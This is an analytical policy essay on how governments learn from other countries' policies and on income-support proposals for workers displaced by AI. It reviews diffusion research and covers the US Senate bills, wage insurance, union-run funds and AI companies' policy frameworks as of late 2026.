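Suppose a government is estimating how many percentage points a new benefit would add to the share of displaced workers who stay out of poverty. It doubts that the benefit would help at all, so its initial estimate is 0, with a standard deviation of 4 points (P = 16). It will adopt the benefit once its estimate reaches 6 points. Every country that has tried the benefit reports a gain of 10 points. The table shows the government's estimate as reports come in.

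| Countries reporting | Clear results, similar countries (V = 16) | Noisy results, similar countries (V = 64) | Noisy results, dissimilar countries (V = 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 9.2 | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Two clear reports from similar countries are enough to persuade the government. It needs six if the results are noisy, and twelve if the countries are also unlike its own. At one report a year, twelve reports take ten years longer to arrive than two.

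Strong doubts slow learning as much as noisy evidence does. If the government were twice as sure of its pessimistic estimate, with a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4, it would need six clear reports instead of two.

The last column assumes that differences between countries account for half of the variance, and that each country differs in its own way, so the differences average out. But if all the countries reporting were rich and had efficient tax offices, averaging their results would not remove the difference between them and a poor country. The poor country's estimate would stay below 2 points however many of them reported.

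### Children's health insurance in American states

In *States as Policy Laboratories* (2006), Volden found that American states tended to copy successful children's health insurance programs. He paired each state with every other state in each year from 1998 to 2001 and checked whether its program became more like the other's. States also followed those with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just nearby ones.

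A policy's success elsewhere mattered more to governments deciding whether to copy it when the change cut a program's costs than when it raised them. That is discouraging for displaced workers, since supporting them would raise costs. Success also mattered more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did.

The states also had a clear measure of success, whereas countries would struggle to compare their responses to AI job loss because it is hard to identify.

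### Left and right governments draw different lessons

Support for the unemployed divides parties more than children's health insurance does. *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?* (Gilardi 2010) studied cuts in unemployment benefits in 18 OECD countries. In 15 of them, benefits as a share of earlier wages had fallen from their post-1975 peak, by more than 10 percentage points in seven. Cuts were politically risky, since a majority in each of 13 OECD countries surveyed in 1996 opposed spending less on unemployment benefits.

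Gilardi also compared countries in pairs, which gave him 3,332 observations. For each pair and year, he recorded whether one country cut benefits after the other had cut them during its latest completed electoral term. He then checked how unemployment had changed over that term in the country that cut first, and whether its governing party had gained or lost votes.

For governments as a whole, neither the change in the other country's unemployment nor the change in its governing party's vote made a clear difference. But a government made up entirely of left-wing parties was about 7 percentage points more likely to follow a cut if unemployment had fallen in the other country than if it had risen. A fully right-wing government did not respond to unemployment abroad. It was about 4 points more likely to follow if the other country's governing party had gained votes than if it had lost them,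 although this estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

Gilardi's explanation is that right-wing governments already believed that lower benefits reduce unemployment, so they mainly wanted to know whether voters would punish them for cutting benefits. Left-wing governments doubted that cuts worked and needed evidence that they did. He could not measure these beliefs, so he inferred them from each government's party. Governments also had to choose which signal to follow, because falling unemployment and vote gains for the governing party occurred together in only 18.7% of the observations.

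The evidence that governments learned from unemployment results is weaker for larger reforms. When Gilardi counted only cuts of more than 0.75 points, left-wing and right-wing governments no longer differed to a statistically significant degree in how they responded to unemployment, though they still differed in how they responded to votes. Unemployment may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the cuts, so some governments that followed the evidence may have copied cuts that had not reduced unemployment.

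Gilardi studied only cuts, and the pattern might reverse when governments consider new support for displaced workers. Left-wing governments, which tend to favor generous benefits, might look mainly for signs that such support wins votes, while right-wing governments would need convincing that it works.

Ideology can also lead governments to ignore evidence that conflicts with it. *What is new in the study of policy diffusion?* (Meseguer and Gilardi, 2009) discusses a study by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang of public employment in 26 OECD countries from 1980 to 1997. Governments responded to economic growth in countries that had reduced public employment, but ignored good results in countries that had expanded it. Lee and Strang attribute this to the free-market ideas that dominated the period.

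Covadonga Meseguer's research is more encouraging. She calculated what an ideal learner would have concluded about privatization and other market reforms from economic growth at home, in the region and worldwide. Gilardi reports in his later review that these conclusions helped predict which governments adopted the reforms, though better for some policies than others.

### How to interest a skeptical official

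*Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on whether officials' politics affects what they want to learn. The researchers described other cities' policies on zoning and home foreclosures to local officials across the United States and offered them more information. Both policies involved the kind of government intervention the left usually favors, and conservative officials were less interested than liberal ones in learning more.

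The gap between conservatives and liberals closed when the description said that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had tried it. Either detail made conservatives as interested as liberals who had read a description without it, and about two thirds of these conservatives asked to learn more. Butler and colleagues measured interest, not adoption, and asking for more information takes an official almost no effort. But the result suggests that a conservative government's program for displaced workers would get more attention from conservatives elsewhere than the same program from a left-wing government.

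### What Brazilian mayors did with research

Brazil's municipalities are a place to test directly whether evidence changes policy, because mayors there can decide many matters themselves. In one experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 officials, most of them mayors, how much an early childhood program would raise children's test scores in their municipality. Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and could exchange some of them for the result of a real trial. They offered an average of 45 tickets, worth roughly $36.

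The officials offered about 9% more for large trials than for small ones. They did not offer more for trials in Jamaica and Colombia than for trials in the United States, although a Brazilian mayor might learn more from countries with incomes closer to Brazil's.

On average, the officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the trial's result, so π in the formula above was about one third. They updated as if they thought the trial's result had twice the variance of their own estimate. An official who expected a gain of 0.4 and learned of a trial that found 0.1 would typically settle on 0.3.

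Individual officials' responses varied widely. About 28% did not change their estimate, 15% moved away from the result and 13% overshot it. Rounding may explain some of these cases, because officials could answer only in steps of 0.1. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials resisted results that contradicted their views, but the experiment was not precise enough to rule it out.

The other experiment measured what municipalities did. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 mayors, chosen at random from 1,818 at a national convention, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described several trials in which such letters had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. Attending raised the chance that a municipality was sending reminders 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. In the control group, 32% of municipalities were sending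 them.

The session may have worked partly by drawing attention to unpaid taxes. But the municipalities did not become more likely to offer taxpayers financial incentives, another way to collect more tax, which suggests the findings themselves mattered.

This is good evidence that research can change policy under very favorable conditions. A reminder letter is cheap, brings in money and offends few voters. A benefit for displaced workers costs far more, and a national leader usually needs the legislature to fund it.

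### Why American cities dropped their own successes

Officials should find it easiest to learn from trials in their own city, because they don't have to wonder whether the results would hold there. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials in 30 American cities. Behavioral scientists had worked with city staff between 2015 and 2019 to write letters and emails for purposes such as getting more people to pay overdue fines. The cities had cleared legal and political obstacles before each trial began. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked whether the cities had used the messages since the trials.

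| Type of trial | Messages the city kept using |
|---|---|
| Clear improvement | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| No improvement, or a worse result | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Revised a message the city already sent | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Introduced a new message | 6 of 52 (12%) |

Cities kept only 27% of the messages, and they were hardly more likely to keep a message that worked than one that did not. DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed 118 researchers and practitioners, who had expected cities to keep 47% of the clear successes.

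The sample is too small to show that evidence made no difference. A rough calculation from the table suggests that cities were between 15 percentage points less likely and 26 points more likely to keep messages from clear successes than from the other trials. Cities kept 38% of the messages from the third of trials with the largest effects and 17% from the third with the smallest, but this difference could also be due to chance.

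The difference between revised and new messages is much clearer, with cities keeping revised ones more often. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to organizational inertia. When a city already sends a letter, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the wording takes little effort. Usually nobody has the job of sending a letter introduced for a trial once the trial ends. The difference was similar for online messages, so printing costs do not explain it. It also appeared within individual cities, so it does not simply reflect some cities being better run than others.

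The staff had not forgotten what they found, either. Of the 15 staff members who said they remembered the results, 14 recalled them correctly. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes. Because the cities did not keep every effective message, they achieved only about a third of the improvement they would have gained by doing so.

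Letters are very different from social insurance, but inertia seems to matter in other settings too. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a review of 41 projects funded by the US government's aid agency, which found that innovations were more likely to reach a large scale if they used established distribution channels. They also reanalyzed the Brazilian data and found a larger effect in municipalities that already sent taxpayers some kind of message, although they acknowledge another possible explanation.

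If the same holds for income support, a country that already has unemployment insurance could copy longer or higher benefits much more easily than a country without it could copy the whole system. A successful pilot run by a temporary team would be especially easy to abandon.

### Vivid examples and mental shortcuts

Weyland based his account of mental shortcuts on a close study of pension and health reforms in Latin America, but it also fits the spread of cash transfers. In terms of the formula, officials who seize on a striking nearby example give far too much weight to one noisy report and almost none to the others.

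His evidence comes from a few cases, but a recent experiment found something similar. *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites* (Cruz 2025) found that politicians in Chile consistently ignored statistics when they judged policies and relied more on accounts of particular experiences with a public service. They did so about as much as the general public. This does not necessarily contradict the Brazilian results, because the officials there received only a number and no vivid story.

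It is less certain that officials favor examples because they are nearby. In *Why are Politicians More Likely to Learn From Neighbors?*, Cruz and Pereira reanalyzed two experiments that sent information about new policies to local politicians in Germany, Britain and the United States. The experiments varied which places had adopted the policies, and the reanalysis found no reliable evidence that proximity mattered. Officials may copy their neighbors mainly because they hear more about them.

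Some apparent bias may also be reasonable. Gilardi points out that even a rational official with strong prior beliefs will hardly respond to contrary evidence, like the government in the invented example that was more certain of its pessimism. An observer could easily mistake this for a mental shortcut.

Shortcuts can also lead to good choices. In the earlier table, one clear report from a similar country raises the government's estimate to 5.0 points, while six noisy reports from dissimilar countries raise it to 4.3. An official with a week to prepare a proposal may therefore do better to study one similar country carefully than to skim evaluations from around the world.

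*City Learning*, a survey of American mayors, finds that they sometimes use a different shortcut, looking to highly respected cities with a reputation for capable government instead of nearby or similar ones. Those cities may choose their policies carefully, but a policy that works there may fail in a city with fewer skilled staff.

The other advantage of shortcuts is speed. Suppose a program that looks promising abroad has a 70% chance of helping displaced workers. Suppose also that a government could choose one with a 90% chance if it waited three years for full results, about as long as the quickest basic income trials took. Over ten years, copying immediately gives an expected 7 years of useful support (0.7 × 10), and waiting gives 6.3 (0.9 × 7). Waiting is better only if the need lasts longer than 13.5 years.

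A government could do even better by copying at once and switching to the better program when the results arrive, which would give an expected 8.4 years of useful support (0.7 × 3 + 0.9 × 7). But it would have to be willing to drop a program that had disappointed. The American cities kept a quarter of the messages that had brought no improvement, and a message is much easier to drop than a payment that people rely on.

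### Whether AI could speed up the search

AI tools could make foreign examples much easier to find. A language model can locate a law in another language, translate it and summarize evaluations of it in far less time than a ministry's staff would need. If officials copy their neighbors mainly because they hear more about them, such tools could point them to more distant countries with better results. But the tools could also reinforce the habit of copying familiar examples, since a model may return the ones people have written about most.

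Finding evidence faster would not have helped the American cities much, since they already had the evidence and still kept fewer than a third of their clear successes. It also would not help with programs too new to have results.

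## National responses to AI job loss so far

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have enacted income support specifically for workers displaced by AI. The closest laws in force cover unemployment in general or restructuring of any kind. American legislators have drafted detailed plans for AI job loss, while ministers in several other countries have only discussed the problem.

| Status | Main examples | Specific to AI? |
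|---|---|---|
| In force | Singapore's jobseeker support, Germany's training allowance, the European Union's fund for displaced workers | No |
| Drafted or introduced as bills | Two Democratic bills in the US Senate | Partly |
| Discussed | Basic income in Britain and Germany, union-run insurance and "AI dividends" in the United States | Mostly |

### Laws already in force

Singapore long refused to pay unemployment benefits, and its ministers often cited generous schemes abroad as a warning. In August 2024 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced a benefit for people who lose their jobs involuntarily, and applications opened in April 2025. It pays up to S$6,000 over six months, falling from S$1,500 in the first month to S$750 by the fourth. Recipients have to look for work or take training.

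Singapore introduced the benefit in eight months, which is quick for a new benefit. It could do so because taxes fund the benefit, so workers did not have to build up contributions first, and because employers already reported wages to the country's compulsory savings scheme. But applicants must have earned no more than S$5,000 a month on average, which is close to the median full-time wage, so many of the office workers whom AI might displace earn too much to qualify.

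Germany has the law that comes closest to covering AI. Since April 2024, its employment agency has paid a training allowance (*Qualifizierungsgeld*) to workers whose jobs are at risk from structural change, including digitalization. While they train, it replaces the same share of their lost take-home pay as short-time work benefits do. At least a fifth of the firm's staff must need retraining (a tenth in smaller firms), and the firm must have an agreement with its union or works council. Because workers must still be employed at the firm, the allowance can help a clerk whose employer plans to automate and keep its staff, but not one who has already been dismissed.

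A European Union fund helps member states pay for retraining and job-search support after large layoffs. In 2021 the EU lowered the fund's usual threshold from 500 lost jobs to 200 and made restructuring of any kind a valid cause, so layoffs due to AI can qualify. An office that cuts a few posts at a time may still never reach the threshold. The fund can pay allowances to people who are training, but not ordinary unemployment benefits. A government must apply separately for each wave of layoffs, and the European Parliament and the member states must approve the money.

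### Britain, South Korea, China and the Philippines

In January 2026 the British government set up a unit to study AI and the future of work and expanded a program of free AI training. The investment minister, Jason Stockwood, told the *Financial Times* that month that people in government were talking about some form of basic income for workers in disrupted industries, though it was not official policy. The government had made a more concrete proposal, unrelated to AI, in March 2025. As part of a reform of disability benefits, it proposed a new time-limited unemployment insurance of about £140 a week, compared with about £92 for the existing benefit.

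South Korea has had unemployment insurance since 1995. Its framework law on AI, in force since January 2026, is meant to promote the industry and make AI safe and transparent, but creates no benefit for displaced workers. The government is also testing a payment of 150,000 won a month to residents of some rural counties, but this is meant to stop people from moving away.

China has relied more on preventing dismissals. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to assess the risks to employment as they promoted AI. That December Beijing's labor authorities publicized the case of a man who collected map data for a company until it automated the work and dismissed him. The company argued that circumstances had changed beyond its control, which can justify a dismissal under Chinese law. The arbitrators disagreed because the company had chosen to adopt AI. Such rulings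 can slow layoffs, but like job retention schemes, they don't help people whom firms never hire.

The Philippines has well over a million workers in call centers and other outsourced services, so companies abroad could eliminate many Filipino jobs by automating their customer service. The country's social security system has paid unemployment benefits since 2019, at half of a worker's insured salary for at most two months. In the earlier invented example, in which new money arrives 24 months after a layoff, a Filipino worker would have to live on savings for the remaining 22 months.

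### The US Senate bill of October 23

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) announced the most detailed of these plans. Ron Wyden, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote the US Senate bill, the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), with the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and two other senators. It has four main parts:

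- minimum standards for the unemployment insurance that states run
- longer benefits when unemployment is high
- a jobseeker's allowance for people whom insurance misses, such as gig workers
- "Transition Wages" for workers displaced by AI who are retraining

Every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. The weekly benefit would be at least 75% of the worker's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum could be no lower than two thirds of the state's average wage.

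The next table assumes a state where the average wage is $1,200 a week, so the maximum is $800. It compares the bill's minimum with the rule used earlier for a typical state, which replaces half of pay up to $500.

| Earlier weekly pay | Typical state rule | Minimum under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $300 (50%) | $450 (75%) |
| $1,200 | $500 (42%) | $800 (67%) |
| $2,000 | $500 (25%) | $800 (40%) |

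Workers who earned more than about 89% of the average wage (two thirds divided by 75%) could receive less than 75% of their pay because of the maximum. Many workers in the office jobs most exposed to AI would be in this group, though they would still be much better off than under the typical rule.

The bill would also widen eligibility. States would have to count a worker's most recent completed quarter of earnings if the person would not otherwise qualify, which would help people who started work recently. States could not refuse someone only for wanting part-time work of at least 20 hours a week. People could also keep more of their benefit while working part-time. If someone with a $600 benefit earned $300 a week, states would ignore at least $200 of those earnings, so the benefit would typically fall by only $100. The jobseeker's allowance might help graduates who have never had a job,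 if the final rules cover them.

Transition Wages are the only part of the bill aimed directly at AI. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, describes up to 26 additional weeks of support during retraining, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years. Either way, officials would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to technology. Trade Adjustment Assistance had the same difficulty with jobs lost to imports.

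Much of the bill is older than the current concern about AI. It builds on the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), which Wyden and six colleagues introduced in July 2025 and which went to the Finance Committee. The new bill's sponsors applied an existing solution to a new problem, which makes a policy faster to design but not necessarily faster to pass.

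This version is unlikely to become law. News reports said it had been introduced, but the committee called it draft legislation and released a text with no bill number. Because Republicans controlled the Senate, Blake thought the bill had little chance without support from both parties. It had not become law by early December, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if Congress had passed it immediately, states would have had until January 2028 to meet the new minimum standards.

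### Whether the longer benefits would start in time

Under the bill, benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0%, or 6.9 million people. If the labor force stayed the same size, a rate of 8.5% would mean about 7.8 million more unemployed people.

If everyone who lost a job kept looking for work and nobody found any, unemployment would reach 8.5% after about 11 months at the fastest of the three speeds used earlier, with a tenth of jobs lost in two years. It would take about 28 months if those losses were spread over 5 years, and more than seven years if they were spread over 15. Even at the fastest speed, a worker laid off in the first month would use up 26 weeks of benefits long before unemployment reached 8.5%.

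Unemployment might also never reach the trigger. Suppose many people give up looking for work, so the share of adults in the labor force falls by four percentage points and unemployment rises to only 6%. The United States would then have almost 14 million fewer people in work, and the 52-week maximum would still not apply.

Some workers could get shorter extensions sooner. A federal program already adds 13 weeks when the share of insured workers claiming benefits in a state reaches 5%, but that share must also be at least 20% higher than in the same period of the two previous years. This second condition suits recessions, but if AI kept unemployment high for several years, the share would no longer be 20% above its recent level, and the extension could end while people still needed it. The Senate bill would revise these triggers and have the federal government pay the full cost of extended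 benefits.

Third Way, a center-left think tank, proposes a national system that responds automatically when layoffs spike. That could be faster than waiting for the unemployment rate to rise, but a decline in hiring would not trigger the system.

### Rival plans in Congress

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a competing bill in September. It would tax large technology companies to finance an "AI Horizon Fund" for job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to statements of support collected by his office in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). The leaders of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, two large unions, praised the bill. Wyden's separate data center bill would also tax the industry, by imposing an excise tax on data center operators and removing several tax breaks, partly to pay for help to workers.

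CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills focus on training programs. Training can help people change occupations, but they still need something to live on in the meantime.

Other legislators want better information first. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs and unfilled positions due to AI. This could help officials recognize the problem sooner, if companies answered accurately. New York State added a question about automation to its mass layoff notices in March 2025, but hardly any employers answered yes in the first year.

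Some politicians want to go beyond insurance. In *The American Prospect* (2026), Representative Greg Casar of Texas called for a mass employment program paid for by AI. In *On AI* (2026), Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, describes growing interest in an "AI dividend" that would give every American an equal share of the gains. He objects that such plans mean accepting permanent joblessness, and he wants governments to aim for full employment instead.

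Americans seem to support protecting workers, at least in general terms. In an October poll that Blake cites, nearly 80% said that protecting workers in the age of AI was very or extremely important, but respondents did not have to choose a program or pay for one.

### Transition insurance and wage insurance

The economist Robert Litan has proposed what he calls transition insurance and estimated its cost (Litan, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, 2026). In 2001 he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance for displaced workers. Third Way now recommends it for older workers who lose their jobs to AI.

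Wage insurance pays people who have found a new job at lower pay. Under the 2001 proposal, the government would pay half of the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the original job loss. Someone who earned $60,000 and found a job paying $42,000 after six months would receive half of the $18,000 gap, or $9,000 a year, for the remaining 18 months, which comes to $13,500. Someone who took a year to find the same job would receive only $9,000, which gives people a reason to accept work sooner.

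Wage insurance would have a moderate cost. If AI eliminated a tenth of American jobs over five years, about 3.3 million people a year would lose their jobs. If half of them returned to work on the terms in this example, the insurance would cost about $22 billion for each year's group, or less than 0.1% of national income.

Congress created a small wage insurance program in 2002 for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the following years. Canada tested a similar earnings supplement in the 1990s and found smaller effects.

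Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find any job, so it would complement unemployment benefits, not replace them. It also would not cover young people who had no earlier wage to insure. It would help more if AI moves workers into worse jobs than if AI leaves too few jobs to move into.

### Union-run insurance

Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, proposes letting unions and other worker organizations run unemployment funds alongside the states. The government would first certify that an organization genuinely represents workers. Workers who lost their jobs could then choose between the state fund and a union-run one. Payroll contributions from employers and workers, plus federal subsidies, would pay for both. If a worker chose the union-run fund, the state would transfer enough money to it to cover the benefits. The fund would pay the worker, help with the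 job search and arrange retraining, and could charge for additional services.

The design resembles the Ghent system but avoids its main weakness, because workers who did not join a union-run fund would still have the state's insurance. The transfer rule also matters. Suppose one fund's members are mostly call center workers with a 10% chance of losing their jobs, and another's are nurses with a 2% chance. If each fund received only its own members' contributions, the first would have to pay five times as many claims from similar revenue. A transfer that covers actual benefits prevents this shortfall, but the state still bears the cost of a mass layoff.

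Alexander Hertel-Fernandez hopes the funds would also rebuild the labor movement. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so many of the occupations most exposed to AI may have no organization ready to run a fund. He wants Congress to repair ordinary unemployment insurance at the same time. A poll for the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his proposal, found that at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. Employers would probably oppose it more strongly than they opposed the original Ghent system, because they would be paying into funds that help unions recruit.

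### What AI companies propose

The companies building AI have published plans of their own. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Both work for Google DeepMind, whose DeepMind Institute published the essay. They assess each policy's feasibility separately from its effects on welfare and democratic power and from how well it would hold up in different scenarios.

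*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind research paper, compares 24 policies with an automated method and favors a negative income tax introduced in phases, along with support for selected industries. Google DeepMind has an interest in policies that make rapid automation acceptable, and the reliability of an automated assessment depends on its assumptions.

A negative income tax has an advantage over a benefit reserved for AI displacement, because officials do not need to know why someone's income fell. But paying it through annual tax returns could be too slow. Suppose the guarantee is $12,000 a year and shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A worker on $60,000 a year who loses their job at the end of June has already earned $30,000, so they would receive nothing for that year. Under monthly assessment, the same worker would receive $1,000 a month from July, but the government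 would need current earnings data for everyone.

Anthropic has published a framework for the United States that arranges policies in tiers. Governments would start with measures for mild disruption and judge from the results whether they needed the next tier. The highest tier is for a situation in which most people can no longer earn a living from work. Adding policies in stages avoids paying for an emergency that may not come. However, unless lawmakers agree in advance on what would activate each tier, every step could require another long political decision.

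### Little borrowing so far

Few of these plans follow a foreign model. Hertel-Fernandez's is the clearest exception, since he points to the experience of countries with stronger labor movements as well as to American history. Some of the AI dividend plans would create a national version of Alaska's oil fund, and mass employment programs have an American precedent in the New Deal of the 1930s. The announcement of Wyden's bill mentions no foreign example. Britain has had a benefit called Jobseeker's Allowance since 1996, but the shared name is weak evidence that the bill imitates it.

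Americans also draw on their own failures. *Shaping Markets*, from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that endorsed Wyden's bill, cites Jacob Leibenluft's work on help for workers displaced by trade. He concludes that support must match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers free to make their own choices.

No international body seems to be promoting a particular program for AI job loss the way the World Bank promoted cash transfers. In 2024, International Monetary Fund staff recommended broader social protection and better unemployment insurance, and advised against special taxes on AI. The ILO has promoted unemployment insurance for a century. Anthropic says the principles of its framework should apply worldwide, but that the right policies depend on each country's labor law and social contract.

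For now, countries are mostly preparing separately, with whatever they already have. No AI-specific program has results yet, so the lack of borrowing does not show that governments would refuse to copy a good one.

### The case for waiting

The simplest argument for waiting is that nobody knows how large the shock will be. American data showed no mass displacement as of late 2026, and a permanent program built for the wrong kind of job loss would waste money and be hard to remove. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) predicts uneven effects and recommends targeted, adaptable policies over sweeping ones.

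Solon, a fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that earlier programs to ease economic transitions did little for the workers involved, raised costs for everyone else, and could keep millions of people out of work.

The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance is mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants were earning less than similar workers four years later. Hyman later compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with workers whose applications went to strict ones, so the two groups were more likely to be alike. Those who got into the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although their advantage eventually faded. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022, after Congress let its authorization expire.

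Supporters of acting now reply that much of what they propose would be useful even if AI caused little job loss. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, calls uncertainty "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, recommends a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should modernize social insurance before mass layoffs begin.

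This reply is convincing for general unemployment insurance, whose cost rises and falls with the number of people who need it. If AI displaced few workers, better benefits would still cost something because other unemployed people would receive them, but governments would avoid most of the extra spending that a large shock would require. The reply is weaker for a program reserved for AI displacement, which would need its own rules and staff before anyone knew who the typical displaced worker would be.

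Whether existing safety nets are enough also depends on how long benefits last. In *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, Monroe (2026) argues that sweeping displacement would require other policies as well, because unemployment insurance can support people between jobs but cannot replace wages indefinitely.

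## Whether imitation could keep pace with rapid automation

Unemployment insurance took 91 years to spread from 10% to 90% of the countries that have adopted it, while pandemic income support took about four months. How well governments could respond to AI job loss by copying each other's policies depends largely on which of these cases it would resemble.

The table compares the main cases. It lists the American states separately because a federal tax made them move much faster than countries did.

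| | Unemployment insurance, worldwide | Unemployment insurance, US states | Cash transfers, Latin America | Basic income | Pandemic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spread | 91 years | Under 2 years after the federal law | 17 countries in 12 years | Hardly any national programs in over 50 years | About 4 months |
| What prompted it | Wars, depressions, changes of regime | A federal tax during the Depression | Presidents' hopes of popularity | Trials, or windfalls such as oil money | Closures ordered by governments |
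| Who decided | Mostly legislatures | Congress, then state legislatures | Presidents, mostly by decree | Legislatures, which mostly declined | Cabinets and legislatures, within weeks |
| Results known first? | Sometimes, from abroad | From Europe, not from Wisconsin | Not in full for early adopters | Yes, for many trials | No |
| Delivery system | Contribution records and employment offices | New payroll tax and state agencies | Surveys and registries of poor families | Temporary in most trials | Registers, tax files and new applications |
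| Coverage | About half of countries; 16.7% of the unemployed are paid | Under two thirds of employees in 1938 | About one in five people by 2015 | A few hundred to a few thousand people in most trials | About one in six people worldwide |
| Duration of support | Usually months, up to 2 years in Denmark | 16 weeks at most in most states | Years, while a family qualifies | 2 or 3 years in most trials | 4.5 months on average |

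The American figures for 1938 come from Price (1985), in *Unemployment Insurance, Then and Now, 1935-85*.

No single program spread quickly, paid enough to live on and lasted. Pandemic payments came quickly but soon stopped. Cash transfers lasted for years but were too small to replace a wage. The American states came closest, setting up permanent unemployment insurance in two years, but most workers could not claim benefits until 1938 or later, and then only for a few months.

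### How far adoption would get

The logistic curve can turn these speeds into a rough estimate for AI. Suppose that 10% of the countries that will eventually adopt a policy already have it when the job losses begin. There is then one adopter for every nine countries still to act. At the end of the 10-to-90 time there are nine adopters for every one still to act, so the ratio has grown 81-fold. If the 10-to-90 time is T years, the ratio after t years is

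r = (1/9) × 81^(t/T)

and the share of countries that have acted is r / (1 + r). If T is 10 years, for example, five years multiply the ratio by the square root of 81, which is 9. The ratio is then 1, so half the countries have acted.

The next table sets T at 63 years, the estimate for work injury schemes from Schmitt and Obinger's data, and at 10 years, an assumed value slightly faster than the spread of cash transfers in Latin America. The "paying" columns assume that benefits start two years after adoption, because American states had to collect contributions for that long before paying them.

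| AI eliminates a tenth of jobs over | Adopted (T = 63) | Paying (T = 63) | Adopted (T = 10) | Paying (T = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 11% | 10% | 21% | 10% |
| 5 years | 14% | 12% | 50% | 29% |
| 15 years | 24% | 22% | 99% | 97% |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. A tax-funded benefit could start sooner. If the delay were six months instead of two years, 45% of eventual adopters at the faster pace would be paying the benefit after five years.

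The table also counts countries at the end of the job losses, by which time many workers have gone years without pay. Suppose layoffs are spread evenly over 15 years and every country has the same number of workers. At the faster pace, about 53% of displaced workers would lose their jobs in a country where payments had already begun. If the layoffs took five years, only 14% would. Savings and existing benefits would support some of the others until payments began. Any gaps in coverage would lower these shares further, and the calculation leaves out countries that never adopt the policy.

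A new kind of program would also start below 10%. If only 1% of eventual adopters had acted when the job losses began, reaching 10% would take another 5.5 years at the faster pace and 34 years at the slower one. But countries differ in size, so if the United States, China and India acted early, they could protect more workers than dozens of small countries.

### The argument that imitation is too slow

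For a country to protect its workers by copying a proven program, five things have to happen:

1. Some country has a program that protects workers displaced by AI.
2. The program has run long enough to show results.
3. Officials in other countries find out about it.
4. Their governments adopt it.
5. The money reaches workers.

The pessimistic argument is that all this takes longer than the job losses do.

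Governments can copy ordinary unemployment insurance from many countries, but no country has income support specifically for workers displaced by AI. When the United States passed its unemployment insurance law in 1935, ten nations had compulsory insurance and another ten subsidized voluntary plans, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1985). Today 93 countries have some scheme. However, earlier experience with lasting unemployment is not encouraging. Price describes how Britain kept loosening its rules and extending benefits, got into severe financial difficulty, and began paying many people according to need instead of contributions. Congress took this as a warning when it designed the American system.

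Even the quickest basic income trials took more than three years to produce full results. In the fastest cases of policy diffusion, most governments did not wait for results. The need for results therefore delays learning, but not necessarily other kinds of imitation.

Learning about a foreign program is probably the quickest part of imitating it. Vega argues that many people can bring an idea into a country, and American officials knew European social insurance well for more than two decades before Congress passed a law on it.

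Governments lose the most time in adopting policies. A bipartisan commission recommended repairs to US unemployment insurance in 1980, and another reached similar conclusions in 1996, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a brief for the National Employment Law Project, an American workers' advocacy group. Supporters are still trying to get most of these ideas through Congress. Ignorance of foreign experience cannot explain this delay, because American experts proposed the changes for a program that already existed.

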